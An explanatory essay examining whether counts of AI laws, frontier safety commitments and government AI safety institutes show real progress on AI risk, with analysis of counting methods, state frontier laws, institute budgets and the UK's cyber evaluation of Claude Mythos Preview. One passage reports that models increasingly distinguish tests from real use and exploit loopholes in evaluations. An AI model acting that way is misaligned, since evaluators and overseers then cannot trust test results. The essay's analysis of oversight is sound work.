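# Counting AI laws, commitments and safety institutes as evidence of progress

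## What is counted and what the counts are taken to show

AI governance is the body of laws, company policies, international agreements and public institutions through which people try to steer the development and use of artificial intelligence. Several organisations publish *tallies*, meaning counts of laws, commitments, signatories or institutes. One of the best known appears in the AI Index, a yearly statistical survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI. According to the *AI Index Report 2026*, US states passed 150 AI-related laws in 2025, up from fewer than 10 in 2020.

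Numbers like these tend to reassure people. *New opportunities are opening up in AI governance* (2023), a post from the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, presented that autumn's wave of new policies as a sign that governments were taking AI risks seriously, though with a long way still to go. *This must be the year the world comes together on AI safety* (2026), an editorial in the journal *Nature*, opens with law counts from the previous AI Index. Readers can easily infer from this kind of evidence that AI itself is becoming safer, but that inference needs checking.

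Other observers drew pessimistic conclusions from the same record. *State of AI Governance, 2025* (2026), from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy think tank, concluded that every major power chose innovation over accountability in 2025, the record year for state laws. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), a post on the blog Windows on Theory, went further, arguing that society is not ready for AI and shows no sign of getting ready. The count of 150 therefore does not show much about progress by itself.

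### Laws, commitments, declarations and institutes

The tallies cover four kinds of thing. One is laws, which are binding and which a state can enforce with penalties. California's SB 53, for example, requires large AI developers to disclose their safety protocols, report incidents and protect whistleblowers.

A company commitment is a firm's promise about its own conduct. The main example is the *frontier safety framework*, in which a *frontier developer* (a company training models at or near the highest current capability) sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, which over 100 experts helped to prepare, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count twelve companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. They add that most such risk management is still voluntary.

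A *nonbinding declaration* is a statement that governments sign without taking on a legal duty. The usual example is the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which named misuse, loss of control and cybersecurity among the risks of the most advanced AI. Not every declaration on AI concerns safety, though. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, found that the word "safety" does not appear in that year's G7 statement on AI, but a simple count of declarations would still include it.

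An *AI safety institute* is a government-backed body that tests advanced AI systems or researches their safety, whatever its current name. The UK has the AI Security Institute, and the US has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The US center runs on roughly $10 million a year, according to LawAI (2026), a legal research institute.

The main events since 2023 run as follows.

- October 2023: US President Joe Biden signed an executive order that, among much else, required developers of the most powerful models to share information about safety tests and training plans.
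- November 2023: the UK hosted the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park, which produced the Bletchley Declaration.
- April 2024: the US and UK safety institutes signed the first formal partnership between such bodies, as ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) records.
- May 2024: Seoul hosted the second summit. Colorado's governor signed one of the first state laws against algorithmic discrimination.
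- January 2025: President Donald Trump rescinded earlier federal AI directives.
- February 2025: the first bans in the EU's AI Act took effect. At the Paris summit the US and UK declined to sign a declaration that 60 countries endorsed.
- August 2025: the AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply.
- September 2025: California enacted SB 53.
- December 2025: Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
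- February 2026: Bengio and colleagues published their second report, ahead of a summit in India.
- September 2026: California's governor signed another batch of AI bills while leading AI executives, meeting Trump in Washington, endorsed industry self-regulation, a contrast drawn in Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026).
- October 2026: by this point Illinois had joined California and New York in enacting a law on frontier models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

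Tallies mostly record adoption, meaning passing a law, signing a pledge or founding an institute. Governments sometimes withdraw these measures later, but a running total of adoptions does not fall when they do.

### Why people count policies in the first place

The worst AI harms are too rare for us to judge whether AI is getting safer by counting them, and one hopes their number will stay at zero. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1 in 100 each year, and good policy would halve it to 1 in 200. That would be an enormous success, but the chance of going ten years without a catastrophe would only rise from about 90% to about 95%. After ten years without one, we would have almost no way of telling whether the risk had been halved.

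Smaller harms are more frequent, and people do count them. The AI Incident Database, a public repository of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI. Its editors depend heavily on English-language press coverage, and the count will also grow as more people use AI, so it is an unreliable measure even of everyday harm. Still, it rose while safety institutes were spreading to more countries. Over the same year, the average score on an index of how much developers disclose about their models fell from 58 to 40.

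Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem an "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities advance quickly and evidence about their risks emerges slowly, so a government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, and one that waits for proof may leave people exposed. Governments that act early cannot point to a fall in disasters, but they can point to the laws they passed.

### The results chain

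Programme evaluators call the steps from an action to its benefit a *results chain*. For AI policy, the steps are adoption, implementation, changed behaviour, lower risk and less harm. New York's RAISE Act, a law on frontier models, illustrates each step.

Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, describes the laws New York and California enacted in 2025, which require developers to adopt safety frameworks, assess critical risks and report critical safety incidents to regulators.

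Implementation means that someone is able to enforce those duties. On 17 November 2026 the New York Attorney General announced a new unit to enforce the state's AI laws, apparently the first state enforcement team to work only on AI. Legal 500's *NYAG's New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026), published ten days later, noted that the office was still looking for lawyers to staff it. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so any count of 2025 laws that included it counted a duty that would not bind anyone for at least another year.

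Changed behaviour means that a developer does something it would not otherwise have done, such as running a test it would have skipped or reporting an incident it would have kept quiet. *Compliance* is a weaker condition, because it requires only that behaviour match the rule. A company that already had an adequate safety framework when the law passed can comply on that point without changing anything.

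Changed behaviour lowers risk only if it affects the source of the danger. A regulator can learn from an incident report that a safeguard failed, but the report makes the next failure less likely only if the regulator or the developer then fixes something. The danger may also come from a developer that the law does not cover. The last step, less harm, is the one people care about, but it is nearly impossible to observe for catastrophes, as the ten quiet years showed.

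If each of the four links had a 70% chance of holding, given that the ones before it held, the whole chain would hold about 24% of the time. The 70% is invented, and it may be too low for a well-drafted law with a motivated regulator. But the example shows how someone can be fairly confident about each step and still have poor grounds for confidence in the result.

### How far a rising tally should move a belief

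A tally could still be useful evidence even though it covers only the first step, in the way that a barometer is useful without being the weather. How useful depends on the *likelihood ratio*. This is the probability of seeing the evidence if a hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief, then gives:

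new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves a belief unchanged. Suppose AI risk is either falling or rising, with even odds, and that tallies rise in 90% of the worlds where risk falls and 85% of the worlds where it rises. The ratio is then 0.90 / 0.85, or about 1.06. A rising tally lifts the probability that risk is falling from 50% to 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.85), or about 51%, a gain of a little over one percentage point. Under the numbers given earlier, ten quiet years move the belief by almost exactly the same amount, even though people turned to tallies because the quiet years were so uninformative.

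How much a rising tally should strengthen the belief that things are going well depends on how often tallies rise when risk is rising, as well as on the 90%. The first figure is easy to overlook. If tallies rose in only 30% of the worlds where risk rises, the same observation would lift the belief from 50% to 75%.

Combining several tallies doesn't help much either. Four independent tallies, each with a ratio of 1.06, would raise the belief to about 56%. The true figure would be lower because the same events prompt laws, pledges, declarations and institutes, so counts of them are far from independent.

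With these numbers, a tally that fails to rise is more informative than one that rises. It happens in 10% of the cases where risk falls and 15% of those where risk rises, so it would lower the belief that risk is falling to 40%. For some published series, this can never happen. The chart in Our World in Data's *Cumulative AI-related bills passed into law since 2016, as of 2025* (2026), which brings the AI Index law count to a general audience, adds each year's laws to all the earlier ones. This total cannot fall whatever happens to risk, so the fact that it is higher than last year has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, and only its rate of growth could be evidence.

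### Why the count may rise because risk rises

The 85% cannot be measured directly, so the case for a figure that high has to rest on what makes legislators act. Much of the evidence suggests that they act because AI is becoming more capable and more visible. Stanford HAI counted 18 witnesses at US congressional hearings on AI in 2022 and 131 in 2023, and linked the jump to the arrival of generative AI tools in late 2022. TIME, looking back on 2023, attributed the rush to regulate to AI's rapid progress and its makers' warnings about extinction. In the press release for its yearly survey of state bills, the technology trade body CCIA (2026) quotes its state policy director saying that AI is advancing rapidly and that state lawmakers are responding. CCIA objects to much of this legislation, so it has no motive to flatter the lawmakers.

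Public alarm also adds to the number of AI laws. An Associated Press story carried by Boston 25 News, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, describes Governor Kathy Hochul signing a chatbot law in October 2026, during her re-election campaign and amid growing warnings of existential risk. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters in the midterm elections a few weeks later told an NBC exit poll that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. Politicians who read that poll will presumably pass more AI laws in 2027, whether the risk rises or falls.

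More capable AI can do more damage, and it also frightens voters and legislators into acting. Statisticians call this *confounding*, because a third factor affects both things being compared. If the effect on voters and legislators is strong enough, tallies become more likely to rise when risk is rising than when it is falling (a likelihood ratio below 1), and a rising tally is then mild evidence of rising risk. For example, if tallies rise in 85% of cases where risk falls and 95% of cases where it rises, a rising tally lowers the probability that risk is falling from 50% to 47%.

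Laws can reduce risk even while total risk rises. Suppose that new capabilities would have tripled the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 0.5% to 1.5%, and that new laws hold it to 1.2%. The laws have removed a fifth of the danger, but a catastrophe is still more than twice as likely as before. A tally of policies is weak evidence both on whether risk has fallen and on whether it is lower than it would have been without them. To find out whether the policies have lowered risk, a researcher needs a comparison case with similar AI and different rules, which is very hard to find when every government faces the same handful of models.

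The optimists of 2023 have a good argument for a narrower claim, that governments were paying attention to AI risk. Many stories of AI disaster assumed that governments would ignore the problem until it was too late. If that had been right, hearings, summits and laws would have been scarce, so the wave of them in 2023 was strong evidence against it. 80,000 Hours claimed something close to this, that governments were taking the risks seriously. The wave also gave people who had expected governments to ignore the problem some reason to be more hopeful about risk itself. If they had thought tallies would rise in 60% of the worlds where risk rises and 90% of the worlds where it doesn't, their confidence that risk wasn't rising should have gone from 50% to 60%. But they can make that update only once. After 2023 almost everyone expected more AI laws, so another year of them adds no new evidence.

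Brennen found that states had passed 109 new AI laws by 1 July 2026, down from 121 by the same date in 2025, and that the number of states passing at least one had fallen from 39 to 29. He suspects that federal pressure on the states explains part of the drop in the number of states. On the toy numbers above, a falling count should worry people more than a rising count should reassure them. But Brennen notes that the federal government, while opposing state rules for frontier models, had recently restricted or delayed the release of some cutting-edge models on national-security grounds. Those interventions directly affect the most capable systems, but a tally of state laws does not include them.

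## How tallies of AI laws are made and what the laws contain

A count of AI laws depends in large part on what qualifies as an AI law. For its AI Index, Stanford HAI counts laws separately for US states and for countries, using different rules for each.

For the states, staff at Stanford HAI's AI Index search all 50 legislative websites and count each bill whose final enacted text contains the phrase "artificial intelligence". They counted 150 for 2025. The rule is simple and anyone could check the result, but it ignores what a law does about AI. In 2024 Massachusetts passed a $1.26 billion act to modernise its information technology, cybersecurity and broadband, including $25 million for AI in state government. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) lists the act among its examples of that year's state AI laws. Although only 2% of its money is for AI, the act counts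 as one law, just as California's SB 53 does.

The search also misses many relevant laws. A legislature can regulate automated decisions or digital replicas without using the search phrase, and many older laws apply to AI without mentioning it. State attorneys general who have sued AI companies over harmful chatbot conversations have generally relied on ordinary consumer protection law, as Legal 500 notes, and a search for AI laws would not find those statutes. Stanford HAI acknowledges that its filter probably catches only part of what states do about AI.

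For countries, the 2026 edition takes its data from a database called Digital Policy Alert and covers only the G20. It counts enacted laws and leaves out proposals, which makes a large difference in the US, where members of Congress proposed 221 AI bills in 2024 and passed 4. An omnibus law, which bundles many separate provisions into one act, counts once however many of its provisions concern AI. The standard example is the yearly US defence authorisation act, which absorbs smaller bills that members first proposed on their own. Under these rules, the G20 countries passed 11 AI laws in 2025.

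Stanford HAI warns that the omnibus rule may make its figure understate how much policymaking is going on, and that a single major law can matter more than dozens of narrow ones. It also says readers should take its map of national AI strategies as a record of policy intent, not progress.

### What a change of method does to the total

The 2025 edition counted differently. Its staff searched the legislation of 114 countries, plus Hong Kong and Macao, for "artificial intelligence" and found 204 laws passed between 2016 and 2024, 40 of them in 2024. The country totals in the 2026 edition add up to only 96 laws between 2016 and 2025, even though they cover an extra year. A reader comparing the two editions would see 40 laws in 2024 and 11 in 2025, and could easily conclude that lawmaking on AI had collapsed.

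Much of the difference comes from scope. Portugal, with 20 laws, and Belgium, with 18, were near the top of the old list, and neither is a member of the G20. But the totals for individual countries also changed.

| Country | Laws 2016–2024, 2025 edition | Laws 2016–2025, 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 27 | 25 |
| Russia | 20 | 5 |
| South Korea | 13 | 17 |
| Italy | 10 | 9 |
| United Kingdom | 10 | 6 |
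| France | 9 | 10 |
| China | 4 | 1 |
| Germany | 4 | 5 |
| Japan | 4 | 10 |

The oddest change is in Russia's count, which was seven laws for 2024 alone under the old method and is five for the whole decade under the new one. The old figure was the highest of any country that year. Stanford HAI notes that the method has changed and that the numbers may not match. The 2025 edition was not comparable with earlier editions either, because its staff had dropped some countries whose legislative databases they could not reliably access.

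The new country chart also has no bar for the European Union, which is itself a G20 member. So the EU's AI Act, probably the most far-reaching AI law anywhere, does not seem to be among the 96.

The state series looks much more solid than the country series, which can't support any claim about a trend across editions. The 2025 edition lists 42 laws for California, 5 for Texas and 8 for New York. The 2026 edition adds 20, 12 and 10 for 2025 and reports totals of 62, 17 and 18, as expected if the method didn't change. The counts of 131 state laws in 2024 and 150 in 2025 are therefore probably comparable.

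### Rival counts of the same laws

At least two other groups counted state AI laws for 2025. Brennen, of New York University's Center on Technology Policy, gives 159, and *2025 State of State AI Policy*, from the tracking site MultiState.ai, gives 144. These totals and Stanford HAI's 150 lie within about 10% of each other, which is somewhat reassuring, though the groups may have counted different laws. The totals for 2024 differ more, with 99 laws in MultiState.ai's count and 131 in Stanford HAI's. As a result, the number of state AI laws grew by 45% in 2025 on MultiState.ai's count but by only 15% on Stanford HAI's.

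How broadly the subject is defined makes an even larger difference. NYU counts laws on data centres separately, and found 37 in 2025. *State Technology Policy Report 2025* (Brennen, Mohammed and colleagues, 2025) counts 345 state laws on technology as a whole. A speaker who wanted a bigger number than the 159 AI laws could accurately cite 196 by including data centres, or 345 by including all technology laws.

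NYU counts 109 AI laws in 29 states for the first half of 2026, while the Transparency Coalition (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards and advises bill authors, reports 84 in 27 states over nearly the same months. The Transparency Coalition's definition ought to be wider, since it includes bills "passed or enacted", and a bill can pass a legislature without becoming law. The gap of 25 laws presumably comes from different views of what an AI law is. The Transparency Coalition's own view isn't especially narrow, since its highlights include a measure limiting pupils' use of digital devices during the school day and another affirming that public school teachers must be human.

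A difference of this size is enough to create a false trend. NYU's series fell by 10% in a year, but a journalist who compared NYU's 121 for mid-2025 with the Transparency Coalition's 84 would report a fall of 31%.

None of these groups appears to have published a total for the whole of 2026 by the start of December. CCIA's review of the year, published on 1 December, describes the legislation without counting the laws. NYU publishes its annual summary each December, so a figure should follow. In 2025 NYU's count grew from 121 at mid-year to 159 at the end. The same proportional growth from 109 would give a rough projection of 143 for 2026.

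California will account for a good share of the laws since July. According to Blank Rome's *The BR Privacy, Security & AI Download* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, Governor Gavin Newsom signed 13 AI laws and, separately, more than a dozen bills to protect children online. One of the children's bills regulates companion chatbots, products designed to act as a friend or partner, and every tracker should count it. Another bars platforms from offering addictive features such as algorithmic feeds to users under 16, and trackers could reasonably disagree about whether to count it. The projection is already close to the 2025 figures, so choices like these may determine whether 2026 counts as a record year or a decline.

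### What the laws are about

Most of the state laws concern everyday uses of AI. Companion chatbots were the most active topic of 2026, with more than 100 bills introduced and 14 enacted by July. Most of the 14 build on earlier laws in California and New York that require operators to warn users they are not talking to a human and to deal with risks such as self-harm. At least six more laws restrict how health insurers use AI. Others limit using AI to set prices, or tighten the rules on professional licensing. These laws may well protect people, but they have little to do with the catastrophic risks that lead many readers to look at AI policy counts.

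*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examined 684 US federal documents whose last major activity fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. The documents come from AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies kept by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. Researchers at MIT had already classified more than 1,000 AGORA documents in their AI Governance Mapping Project, scoring each on 24 kinds of AI risk. A score of 1 means the document doesn't mention the risk, and a 2 means it mentions the risk briefly but includes no specific measures. A 3, which the researchers call good coverage, means it includes clear measures or procedures, typically in at least a paragraph.

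Hung and colleagues turn the scores into two measures:

breadth = documents that mention a risk ÷ 684

depth = documents with good coverage of a risk ÷ documents that mention it

Multiplying the two gives the share of all documents that deal with a risk in any detail. The figures for six of the risks are below, with breadth calculated from the published document counts.

| Risk | Documents mentioning it | Breadth | Documents with good coverage | Depth |
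|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 | 48.5% | 73 | 22.0% |
| Competitive dynamics (an AI race) | 251 | 36.7% | 41 | 16.3% |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18.0% | 40 | 32.5% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 16.4% | 48 | 42.9% |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with human goals | 38 | 5.6% | 10 | 26.3% |
| Risks from many AI agents interacting | 9 | 1.3% | 1 | 11.1% |

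About one document in 17 covers dangerous capabilities in detail, meaning abilities such as deception, cyber-offence, weapons development and self-replication. One in 68 does so for misalignment, the usual term for the problem of AI systems pursuing goals of their own. One of the 684 documents gives good coverage to the risks of many agents interacting. Experts in a separate survey that the paper uses rated several sectors of the economy as highly vulnerable to those risks.

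The documents include both enacted and proposed texts, so Hung and colleagues say they are mainly measuring attention. Few federal AI bills pass, so many of the congressional documents probably never became law. This makes the low numbers more striking. If ten documents, including proposals, set out measures against misalignment, then at most ten such documents are in force, assuming the scoring is right.

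The scores may be wrong, because a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, assigned them. The MIT team chose it after comparing several models with expert reviewers on only six documents. If the model wrongly detected a mention of misalignment in just 2% of the 684 documents, that would be about 14 documents, more than a third of the 38 counted as mentioning it. The model may also have missed some mentions. Errors of this kind can't explain the gap between 332 mentions and 9, but the difference between a depth of 26% and one of 32% is too small to rely on.

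The researchers also gave every document equal weight, so a narrow bill counts as much as a major executive order. AGORA leaves out general laws that cover AI without naming it, and Hung and colleagues say thin coverage doesn't prove a risk is badly governed. Lawmakers may deliberately keep a text short so the rules stay flexible. Thin coverage is easier to defend for banking and medicine, which have regulators and long-standing rules, than for misaligned AI, where there is much less existing law.

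Some laws in the tallies are meant to promote AI or limit its regulation. Japan's 2025 act, one of four laws that Stanford HAI picked out to illustrate that year's G20 legislation, sets up a national plan and a strategy headquarters under the prime minister to promote AI research, development and use. Montana's Right to Compute Act goes further, letting the state restrict the use of computing resources only where a restriction is "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling interest. The act also requires operators of critical infrastructure under AI control to have risk policies that let humans override the system, but its main effect is to make future AI regulation in Montana harder to pass.

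### Laws that shrank, slipped or disappeared

A law counted in a tally may amount to little two years later, as Colorado's AI Act shows. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024 but told legislators he feared it would hamper innovation. It gave the developers and users of high-risk AI systems a general duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. In August 2025 the legislature postponed it by five months, to the middle of 2026. According to the National Law Review, on 9 April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the act, partly on free speech grounds, and on 27 April a magistrate judge approved an agreement to suspend enforcement. The National Law Review also reports that on 14 May Polis signed a replacement that drops the general duties and sets narrower obligations for automated systems used in consequential decisions.

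Colorado's original act therefore never bound anyone. A count of adoptions still lists it under 2024 and can add its replacement under 2026, so a retreat appears as two laws. A bill that only postpones an AI law will normally contain the words "artificial intelligence", so it would also count under Stanford HAI's rule. Colorado was not alone. Brennen describes a near-total collapse in 2026 of broad state protections against algorithmic discrimination.

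The first draft of Texas's Responsible AI Governance Act, from December 2024, resembled Colorado's law, but legislators removed most of its duties for private companies before passing it in June 2025. The remaining bans depend on intent. For example, the act bans developing AI with the aim of encouraging people to harm themselves, but a company whose system has that effect by accident doesn't break the rule. Either version would have counted as one law in a tally of enacted laws.

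Courts and legislators have weakened California's laws too. In September 2024 Newsom signed three bills against deceptive AI content in elections, and about two weeks later a federal judge blocked one of them over its vague definition of harm. The state's AI Transparency Act, also from 2024, was due to take effect on 1 January 2026, but legislators delayed it to 2 August.

Executive action is even easier to undo. Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, Biden's AI order of October 2023, after about 15 months. Stanford HAI's tally of federal AI regulations includes executive orders. Its examples for 2025 include the Trump order that replaced Biden's policy, the December order against state AI laws, and a rule on exports of advanced chips and model weights that the government published in January and withdrew in May. The total was 59 in 2024 and 58 in 2025, although federal policy reversed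 direction between those years.

### The few laws on frontier developers

In 2025, only two of the 150 laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, dealt directly with the companies that train the most capable models. That share understates their reach, because many of the leading AI companies are based in California and one well-targeted law could cover much of the industry.

SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. New York enacted the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, which gives developers 72 hours to report an incident (Orrick, *AI Law Center*, 2026). Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315. AEI describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Illinois was the first state to add independent safety audits.

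Under a law that requires only disclosure, a developer writes its own framework, and outsiders learn mainly what the developer chooses to publish. The audits add a way to check whether the developer follows its framework. How well disclosure and audits work will depend on enforcement, which has barely begun.

Connecticut is a fourth state with rules on frontier developers, but a list of frontier laws could easily miss it because the rules are part of an omnibus act. The 74-page AI act of May 2026 deals mostly with chatbots, hiring software and the labelling of synthetic content, but from 1 October one section also protects whistleblowers at large frontier developers. A count by title would include only three frontier laws, although at least four laws contain frontier provisions.

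In September 2024 Governor Newsom vetoed a stronger bill, which would have required safety testing of frontier models before release and allowed the state's attorney general to sue companies over harm their AI caused. He argued that its standards were excessive. California enacted 22 AI laws that year, more than any other state, and 20 in 2025. Despite the lower count, 2025 was clearly the better year for regulating the most capable models, because that was when SB 53 passed.

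The frontier laws are also the ones most exposed to federal pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law. In July 2025 the US Senate removed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a spending bill. Trump's order that December tied some federal funding to states' willingness to avoid conflicting AI laws, but it exempted child safety, data centre infrastructure and states' own purchasing. Brennen thinks the exemptions helped steer legislators in 2026. Two Democratic-controlled states passed companion chatbot laws in 2025, and six Democratic and eight Republican states passed them in 2026. Federal pressure may therefore have changed the subjects of state AI laws more than the amount of legislation.

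The proposals in Washington target model development more directly. Sheppard's *The Machine Learning Curve* (2026), a law firm's review, describes a White House framework of March 2026 that recommends that Congress bar states from regulating AI development. A draft bill that became public in June would bar states for three years from passing or enforcing laws that "specifically regulate the development" of AI models. Chatbot and insurance laws would probably survive such a ban, while SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 look like obvious targets. If the bill passed, the national tally of several hundred laws might lose only a handful, including nearly all of those written for frontier developers.

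The bill may not get that far. Epstein Becker Green (2026), a law firm that tracks state AI legislation, judged pre-emption unlikely in the near term even before Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November.

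## What the number of AI safety institutes measures

AI safety institutes look like firmer evidence of progress than laws do. A legislature can postpone a law so that it never binds anyone, as Colorado's did, but an institute has staff and a budget from early on. The number of institutes still depends on what counts as one. The international network has ten members, and including the bodies in India and China that are outside it would make twelve. The table lists ten of the twelve.

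| Place | Body | Founding | Main task |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute | November 2023 | Testing frontier models, researching safeguards |
| United States | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | November 2023 | Testing by agreement with developers, standards |
| European Union | AI Office, part of the European Commission | January 2024 | Enforcing the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models |
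| Japan | AI Safety Institute | February 2024 | Evaluation methods and guidance |
| Singapore | AI Safety Institute | May 2024 | Research on testing |
| South Korea | AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | Evaluation and research |
| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | Research |
| France | INESIA, the national institute for AI evaluation and security | January 2025 | Coordinating state evaluation work |
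| India | IndiaAI Safety Institute | January 2025 | Research through partner universities |
| China | China AI Safety and Development Association | February 2025 | Linking existing research bodies, exchange abroad |

The other two are Australia and Kenya, both listed as members in the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Australia joined the network when it started in November 2024 but announced an institute only a year later, so a country can be a member without having an institute.

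All ten bodies in the table were set up between November 2023 and February 2025. The count has hardly moved since, but some of the institutes have changed a great deal.

### New names and unequal budgets

Several of these bodies have dropped "safety" from their names. The UK institute replaced it with "security" in February 2025, and BABL AI's *International AI Safety Coalition Renames Itself to Emphasize AI Evaluation Science* describes this as a sign of a sharper focus on national security. The US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June. MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI* reports that officials linked the change to a new emphasis on innovation and standards. In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator, according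 to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. By November 2026 the US body had its third name, which includes "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI.

An institute can change its name without changing its work. Jay Obernolte, the Republican congressman sponsoring a bill to write the US center into law, says it had "many of the same functions" under Biden and Trump. But its stated purpose has shifted somewhat. NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses the center, says the center will "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. That task may make it slower to publish bad news about American models.

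AI safety institutes have similar names but very different budgets. The UK government gave its institute £240 million in 2025, and the institute's annual budget is about £66 million, according to Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column. In October 2026 the Treasury promised another £120 million for testing, research and technical standards (*Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The US center's budget of $10 million a year has not grown since fiscal 2024, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Obernolte's bill would raise it to $20 million a year, though he thinks the center needs closer to $100 million.

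A tally of AI safety institutes counts one for the US and one for the UK, though the UK institute has a much larger budget and staff. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, puts the US center's budget at about an eighth of the UK institute's. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from the AI policy news site Transformer, puts it at slightly more than a sixth. Most of the difference between the two estimates comes from a $10 million loan spread over two years, which Transformer includes. Transformer also reports that the UK institute has more than three times as many staff.

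The US center had a bad 2026, but the number of US institutes stayed at one. In April the White House removed the center's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also acting director. In June the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments of models. ABC News reported in November, citing two former officials, that center officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings the industry dislikes. Others argue that being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and money.

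### What an institute can do, step by step

An institute can lower risk by testing models if it gets access to them and reports the results, and if someone then acts on the reports.

Only the EU's AI Office has a legal right to access developers' models. Since August 2026, the AI Act has let the European Commission require developers of general-purpose models to hand over documents and open their models to evaluation.

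The UK and US institutes rely on companies' consent to test their models. By May 2026, five developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI) had agreed to let the US center, CAISI, test models before release, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI* reports that Microsoft signed a similar agreement with the UK institute. CAISI said that month that it had completed more than 40 evaluations and that developers often supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Those versions help testers see what a model could do for someone who got around its safeguards.

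A June 2026 executive order, EO 14409, added a second voluntary route. It asks developers to give the government access to any model above a classified threshold of cyber capability for up to 30 days before its first release to "trusted partners" (Federation of American Scientists, *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, 2026). The order expressly creates no power to license or pre-approve models, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026).

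The institutes of Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France and India can't compel developers to give them access. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to tell the science ministry, not the institute, how they manage risks. China's association can't compel access either, though the country's internet regulator requires security assessments of many public generative AI services before launch. A count of institutes leaves out that regulator, which has more control over releases than almost any institute on the list.

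Testing a model that is already public requires skill but no legal power. Bengio and colleagues report that pre-release testing has become less reliable, because models more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Testers can therefore miss dangerous capabilities. The network's first guidance document, finished in July 2026, gives outside evaluators non-binding advice on choosing benchmarks, making results comparable and drawing out a model's full abilities.

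How much an institute reports depends mostly on its government. The UK institute publishes many of its results, while the US center no longer publishes its assessments. Some secrecy is sensible, and Canada's institute argues that evaluators should share as much as possible about their aims and methods but withhold details that could help someone build a weapon or defeat a safeguard. Under EO 14409 even the standard is secret. The director of the National Security Agency sets it and decides which models meet it, so the Federation of American Scientists warns that no outside expert could catch mistakes.

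Most institutes have no power to act on a report. The European Commission can fine a developer or order it to reduce a risk, restrict a model or withdraw it, but it gained these powers over general-purpose models only in August 2026. The UK institute has no direct regulatory powers. According to Transformer, nobody in the US federal government or at the frontier companies has a legal duty to listen to the center. Other parts of the US government can still act, as they did over Anthropic's Mythos models.

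### What happened after the UK tested Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, on 7 April 2026. The UK institute had early access, according to *That Mythos moment*, a note by the law firm Stephenson Harwood. Governments wanted an independent assessment of whether the model was as big a step as Anthropic claimed.

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports two kinds of tests. In short exercises, the model had to find and exploit a weakness in a target system. It succeeded 73% of the time at expert level, where no model had completed any exercise before April 2025. The other test simulated an attack on a whole corporate network, in 32 steps that the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10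 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access. The institute couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones, because the simulations had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The model failed a second simulation, which involved industrial systems.

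*Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a month later a newer version finished the corporate simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial one in 3 of 10. On its own, the rise from 3 to 6 on the corporate simulation is weak evidence of improvement, because if the two versions were equally capable, luck would produce a gap at least that large in the newer one's favour nearly one time in five.

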